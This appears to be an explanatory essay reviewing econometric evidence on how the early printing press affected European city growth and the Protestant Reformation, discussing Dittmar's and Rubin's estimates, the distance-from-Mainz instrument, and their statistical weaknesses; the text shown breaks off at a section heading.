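# What econometric studies of early printing imply for forecasting AI's political effects

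## The spread of printing and how economists study its effects

Johannes Gutenberg developed the printing press with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. It made texts far cheaper to copy and reached most of Europe within fifty years. Historians have long said it contributed to the Protestant Reformation, the sixteenth-century revolt that ended the Catholic Church's monopoly on religion in western Europe. People who predict how generative AI (software that writes text and makes images on request) will affect politics often cite the press as a precedent, so it matters what researchers have actually measured about it.

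Most econometric studies of early printing compare individual towns. Since about 2010, economists and sociologists have matched the dates of the first presses in hundreds of towns with records of population, religion and conflict to see whether towns with a press developed differently from similar towns without one.

### From Mainz to 205 cities

Economists count a place as an early adopter, or press city, if at least one press started work there between about 1450 and 1500. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, combined three lists of early printing places and found that 205 of the 1,811 historic cities in the countries concerned, about 11 percent, had a press by 1500. Italy had 56 of these press cities, Germany 40, France 39 and England only 3. Forty of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500, so researchers can compare large cities with and without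 one.

Over the same half-century, the real price of books fell by about two-thirds. Prices then fell more slowly, with Dutch prices going from a third of the pre-Gutenberg level in 1500 to a sixth in 1800. Martin Luther, a theologian at Wittenberg, issued his theses against the sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin) in 1517, some 67 years after the invention. By then, the steepest fall in prices was over and printing was an established trade.

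Printing was a risky trade to enter. Type metal had to be hard but not brittle and keep its shape as it cooled, and printers achieved this with a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony that they kept secret. No known printed manual explained the process until 1540. Almost all the men who founded presses before 1500 were Germans, and most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from former apprentices. A printer who could not cast type had to buy equipment worth four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, then pay for paper long before the books sold. Printers therefore looked for a financial backer and a town with steady demand, such as a university town or a seat of government. Guilds and princes put few obstacles in their way. Luck also affected where presses opened. Some early printers wandered until they found a patron, and the first press in Paris was a project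 of two Sorbonne professors. The central difficulty in all the statistical work is determining how far the locations of presses were due to luck and how far printers chose towns that were going to prosper anyway.

A press's location mattered because books were heavy and damp ruined them. Late sixteenth-century contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers added 20 percent to the sale price for a journey of about 360 kilometres. Freight and insurance on 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Texts therefore spread mostly through reprinting. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a work from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer usually reprinted it instead of importing many copies. Pamphlets, booklets and other small print jobs travelled even less than bound books. In a summary for general readers, Dittmar adds that workshops also benefited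 their own towns by bringing scholars, merchants and mechanics together in person.

### Why so much of the evidence is German

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, was an elective monarchy whose emperor shared power with princes and self-governing towns. This division of power made the Reformation hard to stop, as Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016) explain in *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, a survey of the quantitative research. The emperor needed princes and city magistrates to enforce Catholic worship, and many had their own reasons to refuse. When Charles V tried force in 1546, he won on the battlefield, but a revolt of the princes drove him into Italy by 1552.

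Religion was thus a local decision. In the 65 free imperial cities, which answered only to the emperor, magistrates could keep the old church or replace it, often under pressure from guildsmen and other citizens. Fifty of these cities adopted the Reformation. Elsewhere, princes decided for their territories, sometimes against the wishes of the population. This gives statisticians a rare chance to compare hundreds of places with a similar language and culture that each made a recorded decision on the same political question. However, the whole Empire is still only one historical case, a limitation that Becker and colleagues point out.

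Few people could read, but the reformers' pamphlets often carried woodcut pictures, and travelling preachers passed the contents on aloud. A press could therefore also influence people who were illiterate.

### The catalogues and the population figures

The main source for books printed before 1501, known as incunabula, is the British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue (ISTC)*, which records nearly everything printed from movable type in that period. In October 2024 it listed 30,596 editions, including a few from the sixteenth century that earlier cataloguers had misdated. Dittmar used a 1998 version with 27,873 records, of which 1,352 had no date or a date outside the period and 738 had no certain city. For later years researchers use the Universal Short Title Catalogue, which runs to 1700. It lists more than 1.65 million editions in 7 million surviving copies, according to the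 University of St Andrews' *Hidden receipts, unknown printers and gold-tipped funeral poems* (2025).

An edition is all the copies that a shop printed from one setting of type, so a run of 200 and a run of 1,000 each count as one edition. Historians usually estimate the number of copies by multiplying the number of editions by a typical run, according to a note on print runs from CERL, a consortium of European research libraries. Neither figure measures how many people read the text or heard it read.

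The catalogues also miss books that have perished. About 30 percent of known books from before 1601 survive in a single copy, so many others must have vanished. In Bruni and Pettegree's *Lost Books* (2016), Jonathan Green and Frank McIntyre estimated the losses with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. They counted the fifteenth-century editions that survive in one copy, two copies, three copies and so on, fitted a curve to those counts, and extended it to zero copies. A single curve for all formats implies that 31 percent of editions are lost. Separate curves for each format imply losses of about 8 percent for folios (the largest books), 50 percent for quartos and 91 percent for the small octavos, or 62 percent overall. The 62 percent figure excludes broadsides (single printed sheets), for which the separate calculation gave no usable answer.

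Other evidence in the same volume conflicts just as much. About half the editions listed in the account book of a convent press in Florence have left no other trace, yet scholars can identify all but five to ten percent of the titles in early German booksellers' advertisements. The convent press printed many broadsides and other throwaway items, which probably explains much of the difference.

This pattern is a problem for political questions, because the cheap, small items that carried news and polemic are the most likely to be missing. The bias can also run the other way. Green and McIntyre's tentative figures for sixteenth-century Germany show the lowest losses in the 1520s, which they connect with a lasting interest in collecting works of the early Reformation. Some of the apparent surge of printing in that decade may therefore reflect what later owners chose to keep. Dittmar avoids part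 of the problem by recording only whether a city had a press. This measure is crude, because Venice, Europe's leading printing centre, counts the same as a town with one small shop.

The city population figures come mostly from a compilation that the economic historian Paul Bairoch and two colleagues published in 1988. It covers 2,204 European cities that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some point between 1000 and 1800, with figures at 100-year intervals up to 1700 and 50-year intervals after that. Only 202 of them have a figure for every century from 1300 to 1800.

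Some of the early population figures were badly wrong. The *Data Appendix* to a later study of cities in Europe and the Middle East cut the estimate for Cordoba around the year 1000 from 450,000 people to 110,000, and for Palermo from 350,000 to 60,000. From 1500 onward, its revised figures agree closely with an independent compilation by Jan de Vries, with correlations of about 0.99. The fit with other sources is looser before 1500. Most studies of printing use the fifteenth century as the "before" period, so noisy figures can hide a head start that cities with presses already had. A high correlation in population levels is also limited evidence that growth rates are accurate, because big cities are big in any source, while a modest error at each end of a century can badly distort the growth in between.

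Later compilers have filled many of the gaps in city population records with estimates. *European urban population, 700–2000* (Buringh, 2021), for example, uses city-specific estimates for missing values. These complete the table, but they cannot reveal population changes that nobody recorded.

### From comparison to cause

An identification strategy is the argument that a comparison in the data shows causation and not just correlation. To illustrate the common strategies, this section uses an invented duchy with twenty towns of equal size, ten of which had a press by 1500. Over the next century, the towns with a press grew by 30 percent on average and the others by 14 percent, a gap of 16 percentage points.

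Rivers account for part of it. Eight of the press towns lie on a navigable river, against two of the others, and river towns tend to do well in any case. Suppose river towns grew by 32 percent with a press and 22 percent without, and inland towns by 22 and 12 percent. Once river towns are set against river towns and inland towns against inland towns, the gap shrinks to 10 points. A regression with controls makes this adjustment for many characteristics at once. For the duchy it fits the equation

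growth = a + b × press + c × river + error

where "press" and "river" are 1 for towns that have them and 0 for towns that do not. Here b, the estimated effect of a press, is 10. Dittmar's controls include ports, rivers, universities, capitals and initial population. But a regression can adjust only for things that somebody wrote down. If printers preferred towns with energetic merchants, and no source records the merchants' energy, then b still contains their contribution.

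Economists usually express town growth in log points, which are differences in natural logarithms. A town that goes from 10,000 people to 12,100 has grown by 0.19 log points, or 21 percent. They also report a standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved the estimate. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" if, when the true effect is zero, chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Nearby towns tend to resemble one another (spatial autocorrelation), so twenty neighbouring towns provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. Standard errors that ignore this can be much too small.

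A further check, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in affected places with the change in unaffected ones. If future press towns were already growing 4 points faster than comparable towns in the century before 1500, and the gap then widened to 10 points, the method attributes only the additional 6 to the press. This removes the effect of any fixed advantage, even an unrecorded one, provided that its effect on growth stays the same. It does not remove the effect of an advantage that arrived at the same time as the press. If the press towns also gained most from new trade routes after 1500, for example, the 6 points include that gain. Figures at hundred-year intervals make the two effects hard to separate. They also make the "before" period imprecise, since the average press city got its press in 1476 and the century before 1500 therefore already includes some printing.

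A different approach looks for something close to an accident in who got a press. Suppose every printer in the duchy learned the trade in one western town and was reluctant to travel far. Seven of the ten nearest towns got a press, but only three of the ten farthest. Distance is then an instrument: a variable that shifts who gets a technology but affects the outcome only through it. The link between distance and adoption, here 70 percent against 30, is the first stage. If the near towns grew by 23 percent and the far ones by 21, the estimated effect of a press is

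(23 − 21) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3) = 5 percentage points.

The division is needed because being near raised a town's chance of getting a press by only 40 percentage points. The resulting estimate applies only to towns where distance determined whether they got a press, not to a capital that would have attracted a printer from anywhere.

The estimate depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through printing. Suppose the western town also held a trade fair that added one point to growth in the towns around it. Printing would then account for only one point of the difference, and the true effect would be 2.5, half the estimate. Small violations produce large errors because the formula divides by a fraction. No calculation can prove that the restriction holds, so researchers have to argue for it from history.

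Placebo tests, which apply the method where it should find no effect, offer partial help. In the duchy, near and far towns should have grown at the same rate before printing existed, and distance from another town, where no printer trained, should not predict growth through the press. Dittmar runs both checks, using fifteenth-century growth and distances from cities such as Venice and London. Failing a placebo test is a serious warning, but passing one is weaker evidence, particularly in a small sample with poor data, because an estimate can be statistically insignificant simply because it is imprecise.

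Even a perfect version of any of these designs measures a relative effect, which is how much more a place with the technology changed than a place without it. The aggregate effect, which is how much the whole society changed because the technology exists, can be quite different. Suppose presses caused all of the press towns' 6-point advantage. They may have added 6 points to growth in their own towns and nothing elsewhere, which raises growth in the duchy as a whole by 3 points. They may have drawn people out of the other towns, so that press towns gained 3 points, the others lost 3, and the duchy gained nothing. Or books and skills may have spread, adding 10 points in press towns and 4 in the others, for an overall gain of 7. The gap between the two groups is 6 points in all three cases.

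Such spillovers, the effects of one place's adoption on other places, were plausible in early modern Europe. Deaths outnumbered births in most cities, so cities grew by attracting migrants, some of whom must have come from other towns. Dittmar states in a footnote that any calculation of printing's share in total city growth assumes that presses did not slow growth in towns without them. Economists who have looked for an effect of the press on aggregate productivity or income per head have found little or none.

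## City growth with and without a printing press

Dittmar compared cities because national figures had revealed little. A national average could hide the gains from printing if they went mainly to the places where printers worked. But few early modern cities left records of income. Wage series exist for about 20 cities, and eight of these series reach back to the early 1400s. All eight of those cities had a press by 1500, so they can't be compared with a city that had none. Dittmar therefore measured prosperity by population, reasoning that people moved to towns where they could earn more.

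### The lead in the sixteenth century

Without any adjustment, the 135 press cities with population figures grew by an average of 0.27 log points between 1500 and 1600, and the 319 other cities by 0.07, with each city weighted by its size in 1500. Dittmar also ran a regression on 495 cities, adding country, Roman origins and the type of regional government to the controls already mentioned. Press cities grew by 0.19 log points more than similar cities, or 21 percent, with a standard error of 0.06. This estimate is close to the raw lead of 0.20 despite the many controls. Dittmar's explanation is that printers favoured large cities, which tended to grow slowly, so adjusting for size raises the estimate and offsets the other controls, which lower it.

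For 1400–1500, the same regression gives press cities a lead of 0.07, with a standard error of 0.08. Dittmar treats this as a placebo test and concludes that press cities had no earlier advantage, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.23, which includes the 0.19 estimated for the following century. The difference between the two estimates is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.10 if they are independent, so it could be due to chance.

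Another set of estimates uses difference-in-differences on the 202 cities with a population figure for every century from 1300 to 1800. The table lists the press cities' lead in log points relative to 1300–1400, with standard errors in brackets. That century is an awkward baseline because it includes the Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347.

| Cities in the panel | With / without a press | 1400–1500 | 1500–1600 | 1600–1700 | 1700–1800 |
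|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83 / 119 | 0.09 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.15) | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| Seaports | 16 / 29 | 0.27 (0.38) | 1.39 (0.42) | 0.73 (0.34) | 0.84 (0.42) |
| Other cities | 67 / 90 | −0.04 (0.16) | 0.10 (0.15) | −0.01 (0.17) | 0.00 (0.15) |

For all cities together, those with a printing press outgrew those without one by 0.34 in the sixteenth century, 0.25 more than in the fifteenth. They also grew faster in the two later centuries, but those differences are not statistically significant.

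### Ports and countries

Most of the lead comes from seaports. Ports with a press had a lead of 1.39 log points over other ports, which means that their growth factor relative to the baseline was four times as large. Only 16 ports in the panel had a press, so a few exceptional cities could account for much of this, although Dittmar reports that excluding England, including London, does not change the results. Four-fifths of the press cities were not ports. Their estimated lead was 0.10, with a standard error large enough that the true effect could easily be zero but could also be substantial. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the number of press cities, is 0.35, close to the figure for the whole panel, and ports account for about three-quarters of it.

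By 1500, 36 percent of the ports in the panel had a press, compared with 43 percent of the other cities. Marseille, Bordeaux, Bremen and Dublin were among the ports without one. Dittmar's interpretation is that printed business knowledge was most valuable where merchants could ship goods cheaply over long distances. But new ocean routes opened in the same period, and a port that had attracted a printer may also have been better placed to profit from them. The model allows Atlantic ports as a group to grow at a different rate in each century, but it cannot separate the ports that gained the new trade from those that did not.

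The raw figures vary just as much by country. In Spain, the 19 press cities grew by 0.37 log points while the other cities shrank by 0.15. Italy and Germany together had 61 of the 135 press cities, but these grew by only 0.02 and 0.04 log points more than other cities in the same country. In the Netherlands, press cities grew by 0.19 log points less than the rest. Some of the largest leads, such as 0.95 in England and Austria, are based on only one or two press cities. Most of the political studies use German cities, where the lead was small, so if printing changed religion and government there, it is unlikely to have done so mainly through faster urban growth.

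### What happened by 1800

From 1500 to 1600, cities with a printing press grew 0.20 log points more than cities without one, but over the whole period from 1500 to 1800, this raw lead was only 0.07. By 1800, German press cities had fallen 0.18 log points behind the rest and Dutch ones 0.40, partly because of war. In Dittmar's regressions, the lead instead grew from 0.19 in 1600 to 0.26 in 1700 and 0.30 in 1800.

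The adjustment for city size can explain much of this divergence. In the regression for 1500–1600, a city twice as large as another grew by about 0.21 log points less. Over the full three centuries, it grew by about 0.44 log points less. Press cities were large, so even when they barely outgrew other cities, they grew faster than expected for their size. Whether their lead lasted therefore depends on whether growth is adjusted for size.

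The adjustment is imperfect because the population figures contain errors. Suppose the records put two cities at 10,000 people in 1500, one with a press and one without. Press cities were usually bigger, so the one with a press is more likely to have had over 10,000 people. If a later count is accurate, correcting the earlier undercount will look like growth. The same error should also exaggerate the growth of press cities in the fifteenth century, where the estimate is 0.07, so it may explain part of the 0.19 but probably not all of it.

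Many cities in the comparison group acquired presses after 1500. Among German cities that got their first press between 1517 and 1700, the average date was 1591. The later estimates therefore measure the value of a head start in printing, rather than the difference between cities that had presses and cities that never did.

### How a press could make a city grow

Fifteenth-century merchants had to convert currencies, divide profits and calculate interest by hand, and those who did it well could earn a great deal. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics book, taught these skills to young people entering trade. Luca Pacioli's *Summa* of 1494 contained the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as both a debit and a credit. Printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550, some with ready-made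 tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs.

Cheap textbooks also helped schools. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, remembered a school where nine teachers lectured at the same time in one room and nobody had a printed book. Pupils had to take down each text from dictation before anyone could explain it. Platter later worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer.

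Dittmar argues that freight costs and personal contact in printers' workshops kept most of the gains from printing in the cities with presses. Presses also attracted paper mills, translators, booksellers and students. Higher earnings and a livelier town then drew migrants. Industrial techniques probably contributed less, because they spread mainly through the movement of skilled workers.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for each step is incomplete. The count of merchants' manuals covers Europe as a whole, so it can't be used to tell whether their readers lived in the cities that grew. Dittmar and Seabold partly filled that gap when they later found that the printing of business textbooks was associated with city growth. In the original study, however, the number of editions per inhabitant explains little additional growth once the regression accounts for whether a city had a press,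 and in the balanced panel the link between editions and growth disappears. Dittmar suggests that pamphlets, price lists and other small jobs missing from the catalogues mattered more than books. It is also possible that presses were a sign of enterprising cities and contributed little to their growth.

A larger dataset gives stronger support for a link between city growth and the amount of printing. *Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró 2018) uses library records of 5.5 million books from ten countries, not including Italy, from 1450 to 1800. It compares each city with itself over time and allows for events that affected the whole country. When a city's recent output of books per head was 2.7 times as high, its later growth was about 8.4 log points per century higher (0.084 in the units used above). The link was missing in England, where London produced 93 percent of the books. A boom that attracted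 printers first and migrants later could still produce such a link.

Economists have attributed about as much city growth to public clocks as to printing presses. Lars Boerner and Battista Severgnini found that cities with early public clocks grew by about 30 percentage points more between 1500 and 1700, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Learning a Lesson from a Clock* (2018). Dittmar's estimate of the extra growth in cities with presses over the same period is 0.26 log points, which is also about 30 percent. If the same cities tended to adopt both, the two estimates may partly count the same growth twice, or both may reflect a general readiness to adopt new things.

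### The claim that printing explains 18 percent of city growth

Dittmar calculated from the 0.19 estimate that printing accounted for 18 percent of city growth in the sixteenth century. The calculation uses the growth lead of cities with a press, the share of cities that had one, and the average growth of all cities, which was 0.27 log points.

0.19 × (135 ÷ 495) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.19

A gain of 0.19 in 135 of the 495 cities raises the average across all cities by 0.052, which is about 19 percent of 0.27. The published figure of 18 percent is consistent with the same calculation on unrounded numbers.

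This is printing's share of average city growth, counting every city equally. Press cities held 58 percent of the urban population in 1500, and average growth weighted by population was about 0.19. If a press had the same effect in every city, weighting by population would raise printing's share to nearly 60 percent. The choice of average therefore affects the estimate more than most of the statistical refinements do.

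Both versions assume that presses took no growth away from other cities. If that is wrong, printing could have moved people between cities without adding to their total population, as an invented example shows. Take 100 cities of 10,000 people each, 27 of them with a press. Without printing, every city would have reached 13,000 by 1600, for a total of 1.3 million. Suppose printing makes the 27 cities more attractive, but everyone who moves there comes from one of the other 73. The press cities end up with about 14,880 people each and the others with about 12,305, which leaves the total at 1.3 million.

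A researcher who compares the two groups in 1600 finds a lead of 0.19 log points, the same as in the real data. Average growth across the cities is 0.26, so the formula attributes about 20 percent of it to printing, even though printing actually added nothing to the growth of the urban population.

If the lead is 0.19 log points and printing reduced growth in cities without a press by *d*, the average gain across all cities is 0.052 − *d*. A loss of 0.026 log points halves printing's share of growth, and a loss of 0.052, or about 5 percent over a century, eliminates it. Dittmar offers evidence for the assumption of no loss in an online appendix, but a 5 percent effect would be hard to detect in population figures this rough. If books from press cities instead helped other cities grow, *d* is negative, and assuming no loss gives too low a share.

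Migrants from the countryside, by contrast, would increase the urban population without shrinking any other city, so the 18 percent could be right for cities. It would still not show how much richer the migrants became or what happened in the villages they left. Dittmar's higher figure of 68 percent, which uses an instrumental estimate of 0.58 log points, relies on the same assumption.

### The missing effect on the whole economy

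The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 2001 that printing's effect on the economy as a whole was "unmeasurably small", in a passage Dittmar quotes. He reasoned that books were a tiny industry and that buyers responded only modestly to lower prices. If households spent 0.3 percent of their income on books and the price fell by two-thirds, buying the same books would save them 0.2 percent of their income, spread over half a century. Dittmar objects that this calculation counts only the savings from cheaper books and leaves out what readers did with the knowledge in them.

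Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, accepts that knowledge mattered but also doubts that the early effect was large. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, describes the press as one of history's most important reductions in "access costs", meaning the effort and expense of finding out whether an answer exists, obtaining it and checking it. But the chapter also lists movable type among the medieval inventions that did little for total output. Most people worked in agriculture, where methods changed very slowly, and even the best craftsmen knew little about why their techniques worked, so easier access to existing knowledge brought limited gains. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, again judges that although printing put scribes and copyists out of work, innovation before the Industrial Revolution hardly affected the overall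 rate of growth.

Newer estimates for England are easier to reconcile with a delayed effect of printing. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson infer productivity from wages and population. When land is fixed, more workers should mean lower wages, so if population rises and wages do not fall as much as expected, productivity must have improved. They estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800. In Clark's series, by contrast, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues name printing and rising literacy as plausible causes of the change around 1600, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. One country's productivity series is not enough to determine which of these mattered.

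*Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) compared eight western European countries in half-century steps, with 54 observations. Countries that produced more new editions per head had higher wage growth in the following period, after adjustment for trade, institutions, land and earlier wages. The coefficient was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.063, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Estimates of literacy, based largely on whether people could sign their names, had no such link with wages.

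Real wages fell in most of the eight countries as populations recovered from the plague, so "better" wage growth mostly meant a smaller decline. Wages in England, Belgium and the Netherlands roughly held their level. Baten and van Zanden tried to rule out that prosperity led people to buy books by using religious diversity and compulsory schooling laws as instruments, which gave a larger coefficient of 0.37. Religious diversity is a doubtful instrument because it could affect wages through war, persecution or the flight of skilled workers. The study treats books as a measure of advanced reading skills, and all eight countries had presses, so it does not estimate what would have happened without printing.

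These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Dittmar measured city population, which can grow without any rise in average income. When a town offered higher pay, migrants arrived, and competition for work could bring wages back down. Even real gains in press cities could be too small to detect in a national total. Suppose one person in twenty lived in such a city and printing made each of them 10 percent more productive over a century. National output would rise by 0.5 percent, while Mokyr's figures for growth before the Industrial Revolution imply total growth of 16 to 22 percent a century.

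Timing can explain the rest. The wage study runs to the mid-nineteenth century, long enough for reading skills to spread and for science to produce more useful things to read. Dittmar compares the puzzle with the early decades of computing, when no benefit appeared in productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. The comparison makes a long delay plausible, but a lack of early benefits is not evidence that later ones were coming.

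The Netherlands shows why differences between cities may not reveal national effects. From about 1600 it was one of Europe's two leading producers of books per head, and its wages held up better than in most countries. Yet its cities that adopted the press early grew more slowly than its other cities, which grew by 0.53 log points in the sixteenth century. War is one possible reason. Another is that the benefits of print spread quickly to many Dutch towns, which would have raised the national average while narrowing the gap between cities with and without early presses.

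## Using distance from Mainz to test whether printing caused growth and the Reformation

Comparing cities cannot show whether presses made cities grow or printers chose cities that were about to grow anyway. To separate the two, economists have used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed the press, as an instrument. The best-known estimate of printing's effect on the Reformation uses the same instrument, so the instrument's weaknesses affect the evidence on politics as well as on growth.

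### A secret trade that spread outward

Type-casting was a secret, which limited the trade to men who had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had. Records of a lawsuit show that when one of Gutenberg's first partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart before the heirs could get it. Travel was costly, and a printer who had found a profitable town had little reason to leave. A town near Mainz should therefore have been more likely to have a press by 1500 than a similar town farther away.

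The output of the early presses fits this account. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) lists the ten German-speaking cities that produced the most books in each decade. Weighted by output, their average distance from Mainz was about 75 kilometres before 1470, 200 in the 1470s, 225 in the 1480s and 245 in the 1490s. Most of the outward movement happened within thirty years of the invention of the press.

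The advantage of being near Mainz did not last. Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those farther from Mainz were more likely to get one by 1600. Dittmar connects this with the end of the secrecy around type-casting. The most promising towns near Mainz may also have had presses already, leaving only the poor prospects.

Dittmar partially checked the exclusion restriction by looking for differences that existed before printing could have caused them. Cities near Mainz were no more likely to have a university in 1450. They were somewhat larger in 1500, but the difference was not statistically significant.

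### The estimate for city growth

Dittmar's instrumental estimate uses 410 cities and adjusts for size, ports, rivers, Roman origins, capitals, regional institutions, latitude and longitude. Distance enters as a logarithm, so moving from 100 to 200 kilometres counts the same as moving from 400 to 800. The coefficient on distance is −0.06 for having a press and −0.03 for growth between 1500 and 1600, each with a standard error of 0.01. In other words, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press, and it grew about 2 percent less over the century. If printing was the only reason for the slower growth, the effect of a press is the ratio of the two coefficients:

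(−0.03) ÷ (−0.06) = 0.5 log points

Dittmar reports 0.58, which rounding can explain. This estimate means 78 percent more growth over the century. The standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.15, or from 1 percent to more than 200 percent additional growth. The estimate is two to three times as large as those from Dittmar's ordinary regressions, but it is too imprecise to contradict them.

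Dittmar offers two explanations for the larger figure. The first is that cities with unusually high returns to printing happened to lie near Mainz. The obvious candidates are the cities of northern Italy, which was closer to Mainz and better governed than the south, but leaving out Italy raises the estimate to 0.67. The second is that a yes-or-no record of a press is a poor measure of a city's print culture, and that cities near Mainz developed richer print cultures. This second explanation is plausible, but it undermines the calculation. If being near Mainz brought more printers and books as well as a first press, part of the extra growth came from those additional printers and books. Dividing all of the extra growth by the small difference in the chance of having any press then overstates the effect of a single press.

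The growth figures from before printing are a more serious problem. For 1400–1500, the coefficient on distance is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. Dittmar stresses that this is not statistically significant, whereas the later coefficient of −0.03 is, but the earlier one is larger in size. Taken at face value, it implies that cities near Mainz already grew faster in a century when most of them had no press until the last few decades, and the same division would give an effect of printing of about 0.8. The estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be zero or even positive. An earlier version of Dittmar's regression, which compared cities within countries, found that more distant cities grew faster before 1500, though not significantly. The placebo test therefore neither supports nor refutes the instrument.

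Even a slight head start for cities near Mainz would matter, because the first stage is small. Suppose that, without any printing, a city twice as far from Mainz would have grown 0.7 percent less over the century, a coefficient of −0.01. Printing would then account for only −0.02 of the growth coefficient, and the estimated effect of a press would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33.

Distance from Mainz can easily reflect influences other than printing. In Dittmar's figures, German-speaking cities farther from Mainz also grew significantly more slowly between 1600 and 1700. The Thirty Years War took place in that period and was especially destructive in the north-east, which is far from Mainz and lost up to 30 percent of its people. The war probably caused some of the slower growth of distant cities.

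Later work with the same instrument has not reproduced the link with sixteenth-century growth. In Rubin's data for 192 cities, the coefficient on distance from Mainz is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.11, so more distant cities grew faster if anything. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini 2021) reports a similar regression on 446 cities, with a coefficient of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.07. Rubin welcomes the absence of a link because it suggests that cities near Mainz were not turning Protestant merely because they were growing fast. But it is a difficulty for Dittmar's argument, because if being near Mainz brought presses and presses brought growth, cities near Mainz should have grown faster. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of the size Dittmar found.

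### The estimate for the Reformation

Rubin asked whether a city with a press by 1500 was more likely to turn Protestant. A press was expected to have this effect because texts spread mainly through reprinting, so people in or near a press city could get them sooner and more cheaply. Reformers' pamphlets were usually about eight pages long and easy to hide, and preachers used them to bring Luther's arguments into towns.

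The dataset covers 756 cities in western and central Europe and records whether each was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. By 1600, 30 percent of cities with a press were Protestant, against 35 percent of those without, so a simple comparison shows no sign that printing helped the Reformation. But printers had favoured large cities, which were less likely to change religion. Among cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants, 25 percent of those with a press became Protestant, against 17 percent of those without, but the difference could be due to chance.

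Rubin therefore adjusted for population, self-government as a free imperial city, universities, bishops, membership of the Hanseatic League (a trading alliance of northern towns), access to water, nearness to other markets, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement. He also compared cities within the same country or the same administrative region of the Holy Roman Empire. This excludes cities in places where every city made the same choice, as in Italy, Spain and England, because there is no difference to explain. That leaves 200 to 361 cities, most of them in the Empire.

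The table gives the estimated effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last row comes from Boerner and colleagues, who used 764 cities and also allowed for an effect of public clocks.

| Estimate | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression, 2012 | 0 (9) | 9 (5) | 11 (3) |
| Mainz instrument, 2012 | 52 (10) | 44 (13) | 29 (14) |
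| Mainz instrument, 2021 | 33 (8) | 42 (15) | 36 (17) |

In Rubin's first stage, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to have a press. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly an instrument predicts adoption, is between 11 and 14, above the usual minimum of 10. In this type of model, the size of an effect depends on the starting probability, so the effects in the two 2012 rows are for a city in the region of the Empire that included Mainz.

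The gap between the plain and instrumental estimates is very large for 1530, where the plain regression finds no effect. Rubin attributes the gap to the Church being one of the printers' best customers. Other things equal, a university made a city about 43 percentage points more likely to have a press, and a bishop about 28 points. Places with a strong Church were slower to accept the Reformation, so a plain regression compares loyal Catholic towns that had presses with less devout towns that didn't, which makes printing's effect look smaller than it was. This explanation is sensible, but the plain regression already adjusts for bishops and universities, so the Church influence it misses would have to be strong enough to hide an effect of 50 points.

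The case for the larger figure is weaker for 1600. A test of whether using the instrument changes the estimate finds a clear difference for 1530 and 1560, but none for 1600. Rubin also tried a model designed for a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome. The results for 1530 and 1560 held up, though less firmly, while the estimate for 1600 became negative and statistically insignificant. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), the journal version, nevertheless states in its abstract that cities with presses were "at minimum 29 percentage points" more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the 2012 version, 29 is the central estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 56 points.

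Rubin reads the fall from 52 to 29 points as evidence that printing mattered most when the Reformation was new. Later in the century more towns had presses, princes imposed their own religion, and the Catholic Church organised a response. Figures on pamphlets are consistent with this reading. By 1530, 43 percent of the German-speaking cities that had printed religious pamphlets were Protestant, compared with 30 percent of those that had not. By 1600 the shares were 72 and 71 percent. But even the early gap could be due to chance, and in the plain regressions the effect grows over time. The 2021 estimates also rise at first, from 33 to 42, before falling to 36. An early peak is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the estimated timing depends on the model.

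Distance from Mainz could also matter because of the city's role in the Church. Its archbishop was the most important of the emperor's seven electors and headed the largest church province in the Empire. Duggan writes in *Early Music Printing and Ecclesiastic Patronage* that the province had 17,000 clerics, and calls them a perfect market for liturgical books. Rubin's estimate is too low if the archbishop's power kept nearby towns Catholic, and too high if resentment of that power made them more open to reform. The clerics' demand for books also gave printers a reason to set up near Mainz that had nothing to do with a trade secret.

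Boerner and colleagues tested whether distance from Mainz was related to 14 other characteristics of cities. They found one significant link, about what chance alone would produce in so many tests. But that link was with political independence, which was more common near Mainz and made cities more likely to become Protestant. The regressions adjust for independence, though not for any unrecorded regional features that went with it.

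### How fast Luther's writings travelled

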